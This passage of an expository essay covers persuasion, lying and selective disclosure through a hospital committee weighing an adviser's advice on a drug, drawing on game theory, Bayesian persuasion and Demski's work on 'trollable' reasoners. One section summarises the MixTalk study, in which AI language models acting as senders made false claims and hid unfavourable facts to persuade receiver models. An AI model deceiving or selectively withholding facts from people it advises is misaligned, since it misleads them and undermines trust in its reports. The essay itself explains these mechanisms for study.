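Suppose a dishonest adviser could make £1,000 by lying about a routine question and £1 million by lying about drug B, and the committee would dismiss the adviser for any lie it discovered. The adviser would answer ten routine questions truthfully, giving up £10,000, to keep its chance of the million. The bottom row then applies, and the committee can't use the adviser's perfect record to judge whether to believe it about drug B. The record is still a good reason to rely on the adviser for the eleventh routine question, because even a dishonest adviser would want to answer that one truthfully. Sobel uses the same reasoning to explain why long-term arrangements can work without binding contracts.

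Reputation offers even less protection if the committee will never find out which drug was better, because the adviser can then lie about B without damaging its reputation. The committee should give most weight to earlier cases in which the adviser had as much to gain from lying as it does now, and in which the committee would have discovered a lie.

Caring about reputation can also make an honest adviser lie. Morris (1997) gives the example of a social scientist who is not racist but whose honest advice on one issue matches what many racists would say. If she gives it, the policy maker will suspect her of racism and pay less attention to her later advice, so she may recommend something else for the policy maker's own good. In Morris's model, the adviser tells the truth in some equilibrium if the present decision is important enough compared with later ones. If it is unimportant enough, her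 advice conveys no information in any equilibrium.

An honest adviser on drug B has the same motive. Recommending B would make the committee trust it less, while advising against B would make the committee certain that it is honest. Suppose that, for this reason, an honest adviser recommends B only half the time when B is better. A recommendation of B then has a likelihood ratio of 0.6/0.2, or 3, instead of 5. A recommendation against B no longer rules out that B is better, and leaves the committee with a credence of 0.18 that it is.

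### Why lies succeed at all

If listeners always reasoned like this, there would seem to be little point in trying to manipulate them. *Argumentation with (Bounded) Rational Agents* (van Rooij and de Jaegher, 2013) starts from this puzzle. In its example, someone must decide whether to act, and three situations are equally likely. Acting gains her 3 points in the second situation and loses her 2 in each of the others, while doing nothing gains her 0. On average acting loses her a third of a point, so she does nothing. An informer who always wants her to act then tells her, truthfully, that she is in the first or second situation. If she takes this at face value, acting gains her half a point on average, so she acts, and loses 2 points if she is in the first situation.

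If the listener knows what the informer wants, and both know that she knows it, she will not take the message at face value. A rational informer will expect this and see no point in sending it. Van Rooij and de Jaegher find a similar result in games where speakers can leave things out but cannot say anything false, because a rational listener assumes the worst about whatever they left vague. Standard theory therefore predicts that listeners will see through every attempt at manipulation. Some attempts clearly succeed, so van Rooij and de Jaegher consider dropping three of the theory's assumptions.

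One is that everyone knows what game they are playing. In an example they take from Feinberg, Alice wrongly thinks Bob has overlooked one of her options, and Bob knows she thinks so. Without talking, they outguess each other and get payoffs of 0 and 1. If Bob tells her he knows about the option, each gets 2. His message is credible because he could hardly mention an option he was unaware of. The example explains why people talk when their interests differ, but it does not explain deception, because Bob is telling the truth and Alice gains from hearing it.

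We can explain deception better if we don't assume that everyone is rational, knows that everyone else is rational, and so on without end. In one game, each player picks a whole number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average. Nobody should pick more than 67. If everyone knows this, nobody should pick more than two thirds of 67, and repeating this reasoning leaves only 0. When Nagel (1995) ran the game with groups of 14 to 16 people, they picked 35 on average, as if they had thought only two or three steps ahead. Listeners who stop reasoning early can be deceived. A liar who thinks one step ahead will fool a listener who takes words literally, but not one who thinks further than the liar. Van Rooij and de Jaegher cite a result by Crawford (2003) that even sophisticated players can be deceived if they are not sure that the other side is fully rational.

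Van Rooij and de Jaegher also drop the assumption that wording makes no difference to a decision. In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, people chose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. When the choice was between saving 200 people for certain and a one-third chance of saving all 600, 72 per cent took the certain option. When the same certain option was described as 400 people dying, 78 per cent preferred the gamble. Van Rooij and de Jaegher suggest that small words have a similar effect, so a diner may go to a restaurant described as "expensive, but good" but not if it is described as "good, but expensive". They offer no experiment on this and leave it as an empirical question.

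But a lie can also succeed against a listener who reasons perfectly, if she is unsure what the speaker wants. The committee was right to move from 0.3 to 0.68, because B is better in 68% of the cases where the adviser recommends it. Its belief is therefore correct on average, but in 14 of the 100 imagined cases B is not better and a dishonest adviser has moved the committee in the wrong direction. The prediction that manipulation always fails assumes that the listener knows the speaker's aims. When she doesn't, a dishonest adviser can be believed because other advisers are honest.

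### Paying to check

Most real arguments mix claims that the listener could verify with some effort with claims that nobody can verify. *Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) describes MixTalk, a game with this mix that AI language models played against each other. The sender knows the true values of 12 or 24 attributes of, for example, a used car. It chooses which attributes to make claims about, pays a fee for each claim, and adds a short persuasive statement. The receiver can pay to check a few claims, and then estimates every attribute. Only half of the attributes can be checked, and some checks are unreliable.

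The receiver scores points for accurate estimates, with a deduction for checks. The sender scores points for accurate estimates on some attributes and for high estimates on others, regardless of the true values. If a fully reliable check contradicts any of the sender's claims, the sender loses its whole reward for persuasion in that round. Both sides know these rules, including which attributes the receiver can check.

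Under this penalty, whether a sender gains by lying depends on how likely the receiver is to check the claim. Suppose a sender would earn 0.5 by telling the truth and 0.7 with one successful lie about a checkable attribute. If the receiver checks that claim with probability q, and the check never fails, the lie earns 0.7 × (1 − q) on average, which is more than 0.5 only if q is below about 0.29. A receiver that checks two of six claims at random will catch the lie a third of the time, which is enough to make telling the truth the better choice, but one that checks three of twelve will catch it only a quarter of the time, which is too rarely. The receiver can therefore deter a lie without checking every claim, as long as the sender cannot predict which ones it will check.

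Mahmud and colleagues ran a tournament between five models, with 90 rounds for each pairing at each game size. The games came in 30 variants, set in recruitment, medical insurance claims and used-car sales. They conclude that skill at persuading and skill at resisting persuasion are "largely inverse". Kimi-K2-Thinking, for example, was among the best senders but a poor receiver, while Gemini-3-Flash-Preview was the best receiver but a weak sender. Five models are few for such a conclusion, and the pattern holds only if GPT-4.1-mini, which came last in both roles, is left out. As a receiver, GPT-4.1-mini estimated the attributes almost as accurately as the others, but it spent more than twice as much on checks as any of them.

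To test the effect of verification, they replayed one pairing, with Grok-4.1-Fast-Reasoning as sender and GPT-5-mini as receiver, under two other sets of rules. When claims were free and the receiver could check nothing, the sender made many more false claims and the receiver's estimates were least accurate. When the receiver automatically saw the true value of anything the sender disclosed, false claims largely disappeared and the estimates were most accurate, though the sender began leaving out unfavourable facts. Theory predicts results in this direction, but the comparison covers only two models. The version without checks also removed the fee for each claim, which may explain some of the extra false claims.

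Receivers could also improve by checking more selectively. The researchers told the Grok receiver how often the most successful receivers had checked each kind of claim and capped its spending at slightly above their average. In the larger games, its spending on checks fell by about 19 per cent and its score rose by 6.5 per cent, with no loss of accuracy. In the smaller games, its score rose by only 0.8 per cent. But the test reused the senders' original messages, so it does not show how well selective checking would work against senders that had adapted to it.

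In MixTalk, a seller faces no penalty for lying about an attribute that the buyer cannot check. The seller can therefore tell the truth about a car's service record and still lie about its reliability, much as Sobel's adviser is honest until he gains enough by lying. Checking the service record may still help, even if the seller told the truth only because the buyer could check, because cars with complete records tend to be more reliable in MixTalk. The hospital committee should likewise check claims that would probably be false if drug B were no better than A, rather than claims that are easy to check but show only that the adviser tells the truth when someone can check.

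## True facts selected to mislead

An adviser that never lies can still mislead the hospital committee by leaving things out. Suppose it shows the committee five trials that compared drug B with drug A, and all five favoured B. The trials are genuine, and the committee can confirm every figure. Each trial independently favours B with probability 0.7 if B is better and 0.5 if it is not. Each favourable trial therefore seems to multiply the committee's odds by 0.7/0.5, or 1.4. Five of them multiply the odds by 1.4⁵, or about 5.4, which raises the committee's credence that B is better from 0.3 to 0.70.

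That is correct if nobody has run any other trials. But the adviser may have picked these five from a larger set because they favoured B. They would then be filtered evidence, which is true evidence that someone chose because it supports or opposes a conclusion.

### The clever arguer

Yudkowsky introduces the problem in *The Bottom Line* with two sealed boxes at an auction, one of which contains a diamond. Some signs, such as a blue stamp, are more common on boxes with diamonds than on empty ones, but none is certain. A "clever arguer" offers to argue for whichever owner pays more, and the owner of box B does. The arguer first writes at the bottom of a sheet of paper that box B contains the diamond, then fills the space above with every sign that favours B and none that favours A. The conclusion is evidence only of which owner paid more, and nothing the arguer writes above it can change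 that. A "curious inquirer" would first list the signs of both boxes and then work out a probability from them, so the figure at the bottom would depend on the signs.

A listener who can examine the boxes can collect the signs herself. In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, Yudkowsky asks what she should do if she can't examine them and the arguer may omit facts but not lie. Ignoring the blue stamp seems wrong, because it is evidence for box B. But if she updates on each sign as though she had found it herself, an arguer with enough signs to choose from can make her believe anything. Yudkowsky answers that she has to update both on the fact that box B has a blue stamp and on the fact that the arguer chose to tell her so. The probability that the arguer would mention the stamp depends on the arguer's rule for deciding what to say.

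He gives the example of a coin that is equally likely to be biased towards heads or towards tails, and lands on its favoured side two thirds of the time. A speaker flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. If the speaker had decided beforehand to report those three flips, each head doubles the odds that the coin favours heads, and the probability that it does is 8/9. If the speaker reports every head, the other seven flips must have been tails, and the probability is 1/17.

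The Monty Hall problem works the same way. A contestant picks door 1 out of three, one of which has $100,000 behind it. The host opens door 2, shows that there is nothing behind it, and offers to let her switch to door 3. If she updates only on the fact that door 2 is empty, doors 1 and 3 are equally likely to have the money. Yudkowsky points out that the right answer depends on the rule the host follows.

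| Host's rule | Chance of seeing door 2 opened and empty, if the money is behind door 1 | The same, if the money is behind door 3 | Chance that switching wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always opens an empty door that she did not pick | 1/2 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Always opens door 2, whatever is behind it | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Opens an empty door only if she has picked the money | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |

The halves in the table assume that a host with two empty doors to choose from picks one at random. The contestant sees the same thing in all three cases. If she doesn't know the rule, she has to assign a probability to each possible rule. For example, if she thinks the first and last rows are equally likely, switching wins half the time.

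### Five favourable trials

The committee is in the contestant's position. Suppose there were ten trials and the adviser shows every favourable one. If the committee sees five, it can infer that the other five went against B. An unfavourable trial has probability 0.3 if B is better and 0.5 if it is not, so each one multiplies the odds that B is better by 0.6. The likelihood ratio for all ten trials is (1.4 × 0.6)⁵ = 0.84⁵ ≈ 0.42. The committee's credence should fall from 0.3 to 0.15, although every fact it has heard favours B.

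Other rules give other answers.

| How the adviser came to show five favourable trials | Likelihood ratio | Credence that B is better |
|---|---|---|
| There were five trials, and it shows them all | 5.4 | 0.70 |
| There were eight, and it shows every favourable one | 1.2 | 0.33 |
| There were ten, and it shows every favourable one | 0.42 | 0.15 |
| There were ten, and it shows five favourable ones if it has at least five | 1.5 | 0.40 |
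| There were twenty, and it shows five favourable ones if it has at least five | 1.0 | 0.30 |

In the last row, the adviser would almost certainly have found five favourable trials whether or not B was better, so showing them provides almost no evidence for B.

Often the committee won't know how many trials there were. Suppose it thinks five and ten are equally likely, and that the adviser shows every favourable trial. Its credence in B stays at almost exactly 0.3. Its credence that there were ten trials rises from 0.5 to 0.74, because five trials would rarely all favour B. The committee would learn far more from the total number of trials than from a closer look at the five it has seen.

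### When a weak case counts against its conclusion

A listener who expects an arguer to present the best available case can learn something from how good that case is. *Biased information as anti-information* (2012), a set of notes by the essayist Gwern, illustrates this with a calculation. In the calculation, arguments for a claim have an average quality of 1.05 if the claim is true and 0.95 if it is false, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in both cases. An arguer has ten arguments and presents the best four, which have qualities of 1.10, 1.09, 1.08 and 1.07.

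All four arguments are better than the average for a true claim. Taken alone, they have a likelihood ratio of about 2.3 in the claim's favour. But the listener also knows that the six arguments she didn't hear were worse than 1.07. An argument falls below that level with probability 0.54 if the claim is true and 0.73 if it is false, so each of the six multiplies the odds by about 0.74. The overall ratio is 0.40, so the listener should become less confident of the claim. If the arguer had only six arguments to choose from, two would be missing, and the ratio would be 1.29.

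Gwern wanted to show that the "backfire effect", in which a correction seems to strengthen a false belief, could be rational. The notes have a confidence rating of "unlikely", and they mention that a later study, Haglin (2017), failed to replicate the effect. The calculation doesn't depend on whether people behave this way, but it requires the arguer to know and use the best arguments. A weak case from someone who has barely studied the subject is poor evidence against the conclusion, because they might have missed the strong arguments.

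People may also fail to correct for selection even when they know about it. In a 1977 study, Ross, Amabile and Steinmetz assigned people at random to ask or answer quiz questions. Observers rated the questioners as more knowledgeable, even when they knew that chance had decided who asked. A questioner can stick to subjects she knows about, so her hard questions are weak evidence of how much else she knows.

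Yudkowsky also warns against overcorrecting by dismissing unwelcome arguments just because someone selected them. A person who is annoyed by an argument usually knows the subject already, including the best points on their own side. They therefore have no hidden evidence to infer from the other side's silence about those points, and the unwelcome fact still counts. A listener who is new to the subject and has heard only one side has much more reason to be suspicious.

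### Forcing the arguer to disclose

If listeners draw conclusions from silence, an arguer may do better to disclose bad news than to hide it. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives the example of a seller with a box that holds up to 100 apples. The seller can be vague but is not allowed to lie, and buyers know that the seller knows the number of apples. If the seller says there are at least six, buyers can conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and got a better price. If the seller says nothing, buyers can conclude that the box is empty. A seller with any apples therefore does best to state the true number. Grossman shows that this holds even for a monopolist who will never deal with the same buyers again.

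In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) proves a similar result for a salesman who has several pieces of data and may report or conceal each one. In equilibrium, the buyer assumes that anything he withholds is unfavourable, and the salesman discloses everything that matters to the buyer's decision. Economists call this "unraveling". Sellers with the best news disclose it, which makes silence look worse, so sellers with the next best news disclose theirs too, and so on down to the worst.

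Suppose the committee knows that there were exactly ten trials and that the adviser has all the results. It can then treat every trial it doesn't see as unfavourable. The adviser loses by hiding a favourable trial and gains nothing by hiding an unfavourable one, so it shows every favourable one. The committee's rule gave a credence of 0.15, which is what it would believe if it had seen all ten results, so the adviser's selection has done no harm.

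The result is weaker if the listener has limited time. Milgrom considers a buyer who can take in only some of the facts, and finds an equilibrium in which the salesman reports the most favourable ones. A committee with time for five trials is then in the situation described by one of the bottom two rows of the table, and the committee learns less the more trials the adviser has to choose from. It would do better to pick five of the ten at random and ask for those.

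### When silence could mean ignorance

Grossman's buyers know that the seller has counted the apples. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asks why managers are reluctant to release information, such as earnings forecasts, that would change the share price without changing future earnings. His explanation, as *Dynamic Disclosure with(out) Timestamps* (2026) summarises it, is that outsiders don't know whether the manager has any information. A manager with bad news can therefore keep quiet and be mistaken for one with no news.

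Suppose the committee's credence that drug B is better is 0.3, and it puts the probability that the adviser has seen a study settling the question at 0.5. The adviser will report the study if it favours B and say nothing if it doesn't. If B is better, the adviser is silent only when it hasn't seen the study, which has probability 0.5. If B is not better, it is always silent. Silence therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.5 and lowers the committee's credence in B to 0.18. If the committee had been sure that the adviser had seen the study, silence would have lowered its credence to 0. If it had put the probability at 0.1, its credence would have fallen only to 0.28. An adviser hiding an unfavourable study benefits because some advisers have nothing to report, much as a liar benefits because other advisers are honest.

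The same problem arises when listeners don't know how much evidence there is. In an example from *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019), investors don't know how long someone has been trading, so a trader can present a short record instead of a longer one with more low returns. In *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, a seller whose tests are occasionally inconclusive announces good results and stays silent about bad ones, and buyers can't tell whether silence means a bad result or an inconclusive test. *Dynamic Disclosure with(out) Timestamps* studies evidence about something that changes over time. If the evidence carries a date, the sender reveals bad evidence only once it is too old to lower the listener's opinion of how things stand now.

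Listeners can reduce the problem by finding out what the arguer knows. Dye, in *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, shows that companies withhold less when investors are more likely to learn whether the company has information. Even then, companies may withhold some information if disclosing it is expensive. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) cites work from the early 1980s in which anyone whose news falls below a certain level withholds it because the cost of disclosing it exceeds the benefit.

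*Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) points out that an arguer may also be able to hide things from a listener who has only a few options. Suppose the committee will adopt B if its credence is at least 0.5, and otherwise stay with A. If it saw all ten trials, it would adopt B only if at least eight were favourable, since seven would leave its credence at 0.49. But the adviser could show exactly seven favourable trials whenever it had seven or more. The committee couldn't tell whether any of the other three were favourable, so its credence would be 0.62 and it would adopt B. An adviser with nine favourable trials would have no reason to show the other two, because the committee would already adopt B.

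Under this policy, the committee adopts B 32 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent under full disclosure. The policy would fail if the committee assumed that every missing trial was unfavourable, because the committee would then reject B on seeing seven, and an adviser with eight would have to show all eight.

### Choosing what evidence there will be

An arguer who cannot hide any results may still be able to choose which tests to run. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge initially thinks there is a 30% chance that the defendant is guilty, and convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor chooses whom to subpoena and which forensic tests to order, but must by law report the full outcome of the investigation.

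Without an investigation, the judge always acquits. If an investigation always reveals the truth, she convicts 30 per cent of defendants. But the prosecutor can get more convictions with an investigation that always incriminates the guilty and incriminates the innocent with probability 3/7. For 100 defendants, the results would be as follows.

| | Incriminating result | Clearing result |
|---|---|---|
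| Guilty | 30 | 0 |
| Innocent | 30 | 40 |

Half of the defendants with an incriminating result are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict. She therefore convicts 60 per cent of defendants, although she knows that 70 per cent are innocent. She reasons correctly and knows that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get as many convictions as possible.

This is possible because Bayes's rule requires only that the judge's credences after the investigation average out to her credence before it. Here the average is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0, or 0.3. The prosecutor gets the most convictions by making the judge's credence exactly 0.5 when she convicts and 0 when she acquits. A credence of 0.9 would also lead to a conviction, but it would have to occur less often to keep the average at 0.3.

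The investigation does not improve the judge's accuracy. If she acquitted everyone, 70 of her 100 verdicts would be correct. With the prosecutor's investigation, she correctly acquits 40 people and correctly convicts 30, which is also 70. A fully informative investigation would have made all 100 correct.

In this example, the highest possible conviction rate is the judge's prior credence divided by the credence she needs to convict. If she needed 0.9, the prosecutor could get convictions in only 33 per cent of cases, barely more than by revealing the truth. Robertson finds that the prosecutor still gains even when the judge is extremely averse to convicting the innocent, but only if the prosecutor does not underestimate this aversion. Knowing the judge's prior credence also helps, but the prosecutor in *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) does not know it. If that credence were 0.25 instead of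 0.3, the investigation in the table would raise it to only 0.44, and the judge would never convict.

The prosecutor gains because the judge makes an all-or-nothing decision. If the hospital committee gave drug B to a share of patients equal to its credence that B is better, that share would average 30 per cent however the adviser designed its trials. If the committee instead adopts B for everyone once its credence reaches 0.5, the adviser can get B adopted up to 60 per cent of the time, nearly twice as often as by choosing which of ten existing trials to show. This would require a trial that always favoured B if B was better, and favoured B with probability 3/7 if it was not. The adviser might get closer to such a trial by comparing B with too low a dose of A.

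Kamenica and Gentzkow make a strong assumption, that the prosecutor can commit to an investigation and to reporting whatever it finds. They defend it with *Brady v. Maryland*, in which the US Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors must disclose material evidence that favours the accused. They also show that outcomes are the same if the prosecutor can conceal results, as long as the judge knows which investigation took place and can verify whatever the prosecutor reports. This is because the judge can be suspicious of silence, as Grossman's buyers are. No other way of communicating with a rational judge, including one that allowed lies, would give the prosecutor a larger gain.

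Medical research has a similar safeguard. As Kamenica and Gentzkow note, major biomedical journals consider a randomised trial only if the researchers registered it publicly before enrolling anyone. The committee can check the register to see how many trials there were, which makes hidden results much easier to notice. But registration doesn't stop a company from choosing a trial that B would probably pass even if it were no better than A. The committee should also ask how likely a favourable result would have been if B were no better.

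### Choosing what the evidence means

In all these models, and in the formal work on persuasion that Little (2023) reviews, the listener understands what the arguer is doing. Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2021) drop this assumption in *Using Models to Persuade*. Their arguer offers an interpretation of facts the listener already has, without adding or hiding any. For example, a candidate who does badly in the Iowa caucuses might tell donors that Iowa does not predict who will become president.

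In the 2019 version of the paper, Schwartzstein and Sunderam describe an investor who is considering an entrepreneur's sixth company. The first two failed and the next three succeeded. The investor at first assumes that every company has the same chance of success and that any chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely. These assumptions are true in the example, and with the five results they imply a 57 per cent chance that the sixth company will succeed. The entrepreneur says that something changed after the second company, so only the last three results matter. This raises the investor's estimate to 80 per cent.

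The investor compares the two stories by how probable each makes the results, which Schwartzstein and Sunderam call "fit". Under the true story, the sequence of two failures and three successes has a probability of 1.7 per cent, compared with 8.3 per cent under the entrepreneur's story. The investor therefore accepts the false story, because it fits five times as well.

A more careful investor would notice that the entrepreneur chose the story after seeing the results. The change could have come after any of the first four companies, and the entrepreneur picked the point that fitted best. If the investor considers all four points equally likely, the average fit is 3.8 per cent. The results then favour some change over no change by a factor of only 2.3, and the investor would still have to weigh this against how likely such a change was in the first place. By contrast, Schwartzstein and Sunderam's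 listeners have no prior credences in the stories, cannot think of new ones, and do not allow for the arguer's freedom to choose. The paper reports that its main findings stay broadly the same if listeners average over the stories or are more sceptical of biased arguers.

Even the more trusting listeners won't believe just anything. A story's fit is the probability of the facts under that story, which is the denominator, Cr(E), in Bayes's theorem. The probability of the facts given the claim cannot be more than 1, so the fit cannot be more than the prior credence in the claim divided by the posterior credence. A story that raises a credence from 0.3 to 0.9 can therefore have a fit of at most one third. Schwartzstein and Sunderam's example is a basketball player who makes one free throw. For this to show that the player is the next LeBron James, making a free throw would have to be about as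 rare as players like him. Players often make free throws, so that story fits very badly.

Long and irregular records give an arguer much more freedom, because any particular record is improbable even if the true explanation is assumed. Suppose the committee has seen all ten trials in order, and B lost the first five and won the last five. On the committee's original assumptions, this sequence had a probability of less than one in a thousand. The adviser says that the first five trials used too low a dose of B for it to win, so only the last five are informative. If that is true, the sequence had a probability of about 7 per cent, or 90 times as high. If the committee accepts this explanation, its credence in B rises to 0.70, as if it had never heard of the first five trials. The adviser has concealed nothing, and more trials might only have given the adviser more to reinterpret.

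The committee could check the adviser's factual claim by looking up the doses. It could also ask the adviser to say which trials should count before anyone knows the results, but it should insist on a single answer. In *Tailored Stories*, Aina studies people who offer interpretations without knowing what the listener will observe. They can still persuade by offering several, because the listener later adopts whichever one best fits what she sees.

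## Valid proofs shown in a misleading order

An arguer can choose which reasoning to show as well as which facts. When the hospital committee saw that the adviser's premises implied a conclusion it doubted, its credence in the premises fell from 0.50 to 0.33. That was the right response to a single implication. But an arguer who chooses which implications a listener sees can lower the listener's credence in the premises again and again, using only true statements and correct proofs.

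### One implication at a time

Suppose the listener is a mathematician who can check any proof she sees. She has a credence of 0.5 in a conjecture x. Another sentence, y, is provable, but she doesn't know this and gives y a credence of 0.5 whether or not x is true. Someone now shows her a correct proof that x implies y. Such a proof always exists, because a provable sentence follows from any assumption.

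| Combination | Credence at first | After learning "x implies y" | After also learning y |
|---|---|---|---|
| x true, y true | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| x true, y false | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| x false, y true | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| x false, y false | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0 |

The implication rules out the case in which x is true and y is false. Her odds on x fall from 1 to 1/2, and her credence in x falls from 0.5 to 0.33. The last column shows what the arguer kept from her, which is that y is true whether or not x is. If she learns this, her odds return to 1, because y is independent of x.

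An arguer with ten such theorems can halve a listener's odds on x ten times, as long as the listener gives each new theorem a credence of 50 per cent whatever she has already learned. Her odds fall from 1 to 1/1024, a credence of about 0.1 per cent. A proof that not-x implies a theorem doubles her odds on x. Ten of these would bring her back to 50 per cent, and another ten would take her to 99.9 per cent. Everything she learned would be true, but she would still have no good reason to change her credence in x.

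### The trolling theorems

The toy example depends on the arguer finding theorems that the mathematician doubts. Demski (2016), in *All Mathematicians are Trollable*, shows that a very large class of reasoners can never run out of them. He calls the manipulation "trolling". In the simplest version of the result, which he credits mainly to Scott Garrabrant, the theorems come from Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, and the mathematician meets three conditions:

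- A program could compute her credence in any sentence.
- Her credences are propositionally coherent, so they obey the laws of probability for "and", "or" and "not". She need not recognise deeper facts about numbers.
- She gives no theorem a credence of zero.

She responds to each proof by applying Bayes's rule to the theorem it establishes. If her credence in x is strictly between 0 and 1, a troll can choose theorems that push it as close to 0 or 1 as the troll likes.

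Call a sentence refutable if the axioms prove its negation. The proof relies on the fact that no program can answer yes or no to every sentence while answering yes to all the provable ones and no to all the refutable ones. If there were such a program, one could write a sentence G that means "the program answers no to G". If the program answered yes, G would be false and a record of the program's run would refute it, so the answer should have been no. If the program answered no, a record of the run would prove G, so the answer should have been yes.

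Now suppose that the mathematician, assuming x, gave every theorem a credence above 1/2. She would give every refutable sentence a credence below 1/2, because its negation is a theorem. A program could then sort provable sentences from refutable ones by computing her credences, which is impossible. There must therefore be some theorem t for which Cr(t given x) is at most 1/2. When she learns that x implies t, her new odds on x are

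Cr(x and t) / Cr(not-x) ≤ 1/2 × Cr(x) / Cr(not-x)

so they fall by at least half. After the update she still meets all three conditions, and the troll can do it again. To raise her credence in x, the troll does the same to not-x.

One might hope that a clever listener could protect herself by out-computing the troll. Demski considered it unlikely, though not ruled out, that some reasoner would be safe from every troll with less computing power than itself. But the troll needs hardly any skill. It can go through a list of all theorems y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on, and prove each time that x implies the next one. After n steps, the odds on x are

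Cr(x and y₁ and … and yₙ) / Cr(not-x)

If the numerator stayed above some positive number forever, the mathematician would eventually be nearly certain of every theorem still to come, given x and the theorems so far. Her credences would then again separate provable sentences from refutable ones, which is impossible. So the numerator must shrink to zero, and the odds on x must too. The same list works against every listener of this kind, even one who could easily write out the next entry herself.

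Demski's own main theorem concerns a reasoner who updates on the fact that a theorem is provable, instead of on the theorem itself. He had hoped this would help, and it does change which sentences are vulnerable. A troll can raise her credence in x only if she is unsure whether x is provable, and lower it only if she is unsure whether x is refutable. But she remains unsure of both for some sentences forever, and by adding theorems to any sequence of proofs, a troll can make her credence in them swing endlessly between values near 0 and near 1. The theorem also assumes that her credences obey a provability logic called GLS. About a month later, in *Questioning GLS-Coherence* (2016), Demski called that choice "highly questionable" as a model of bounded rationality. Garrabrant's version doesn't need the assumption, so this vulnerability does not come from GLS.

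If the mathematician's credence in a sentence swings forever, the axioms never settle that sentence, and it may not matter much what anyone believes about it. The more serious problem is that a troll can make the mathematician almost certain of the wrong answer about a sentence that somebody will later prove or refute.

Demski worried less about hostile outsiders than about mathematicians "trolling themselves". Someone thinking about a conjecture also proves things in some order, and the theorem applies to that order too. His real-life example of a single step is the Banach–Tarski paradox. The axiom of choice, a basic assumption of set theory, implies that one can cut a ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the original size. Someone who learns this may reasonably become less confident of the axiom. But someone who looked only for strange consequences of the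 axiom, and never for strange consequences of denying it, could talk themselves out of believing the axiom whether or not it deserved belief.

### A listener nobody can troll

The mathematician makes the same mistake as a Monty Hall contestant who updates on the empty door and ignores the host's rule for choosing it. She treats "x implies y" as a fact she came across, when somebody chose to show it to her. Demski reports a colleague's comparison with a ball pit. If someone picks out balls for you, you can learn about the colours in the pit from them only if you allow for how that person picks. In 2016 Demski could not see how to build this into a prior for mathematics. Sam Eisenstat later found a way to do it in four steps, which Demski describes in *An Untrollable Mathematician* (2018).

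1. Give every sentence s a positive probability μ(s), so that all of these add up to 1.
2. Imagine that nature announces sentences one after another, drawing each at random with these probabilities. If a draw contradicts the earlier announcements by propositional logic alone, nature discards it and draws again.
3. Set the credence in x equal to the probability that x turns up somewhere in this endless sequence. Either x or not-x is certain to turn up eventually.
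4. When a proof of s arrives as, say, the fifth announcement, update on "the fifth announcement was s", and not merely on s.

The fourth step is what stops the troll. Suppose the announcements so far have not settled x. The chance that nature draws x next is then at least μ(x), since discarding contradictory sentences only leaves more room for the others. If nature draws x, x is in the sequence, so the credence in x cannot be below μ(x). By the same argument the credence in not-x cannot be below μ(not-x), and therefore

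μ(x) ≤ Cr(x) ≤ 1 − μ(not-x)

No choice or order of proofs can push the credence past this floor or this ceiling before x is settled.

Suppose that in the toy example the only new sentences nature might still announce are x, the ten theorems and the negations of all eleven, each equally likely to come next. A listener who has heard that x implies each of the ten theorems has a credence in x of about 0.09, compared with 0.001 for the mathematician. The implications still count against x, because x is ruled out if nature announces the negation of any of the ten theorems. But nature might announce x first, and all ten theorems would then follow. The floor in this example is 1/22, or about 0.045.

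The credences of Eisenstat's listener also converge, and their final values depend only on which sentences nature eventually announces, not on their order. For any sentence x, there is a finite set of sentences such that nature will almost certainly announce x or not-x before drawing anything outside the set. A finite set allows only finitely many combinations of true and false, so at some point the announcements stop ruling any of them out, and later ones can hardly affect x. If nature eventually announces every provable sentence, the final credences are fully consistent with the axioms. A program can also compute the listener's credences to any desired accuracy in finite time.

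This protection is weak for most sentences, however. Since the probabilities μ add up to 1, at most 100 sentences can have a floor of 0.01 or more, and a troll may be able to move the credence in the rest a long way. If x and its negation were each only a tenth as likely to come next as the other sentences in the example, the same ten proofs would lower the credence in x to about 0.01. Ten proofs that not-x implies some other theorem would then bring it back to 0.5. Such swings must eventually die out, but that may take too long to help in practice.

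The listener's design also prevents it from learning deep patterns. It assumes that nature always draws from the same fixed probabilities, whatever has come up so far. Even after a source has announced a thousand theorems of the same form, all correct, the listener has no reason to expect the next sentence of that form to be true unless propositional logic connects them. Its defence against selective arguers works without any understanding of what they are doing, so it cannot notice that it is dealing with a troll. After hearing only consequences of x, it still expects the next announcement to be an ordinary random draw.

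Appel (2018), in *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty*, tries to remove this second limitation. His proposal adds a growing pool of randomly chosen programs, each of which accepts or rejects possible next sentences within a time limit. A program leaves the pool if it runs out of time, rejects something already announced, or rejects both a sentence and its negation. When the surviving programs disagree about the next sentence, they are weighted by their probability, and those on the losing side are removed. Over time, the listener should learn whatever rules the announcements follow. Appel calls the arguments for this "handwaving". He also found that a correct rule can reach a point where it rejects both a sentence and its negation, so the listener may become nearly sure that a rule which has always held will eventually stop applying.

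### Can a listener allow for everything a speaker might do?

Appel's difficulty may be a sign of something more general. In *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard* (2020), Demski argues that a Bayesian listener who hears a series of remarks from a speaker cannot meet all of these conditions at once:

- The listener has a rich hypothesis space. For any list of statements that a program could produce, it gives some probability to the speaker working through that list.
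- It believes that the speaker is honest, so once the speaker has claimed something, the listener is certain of it.
- Its beliefs are minimally consistent, in that its credences in a sentence and in the negation never add up to more than 1.
- Its beliefs are computable.

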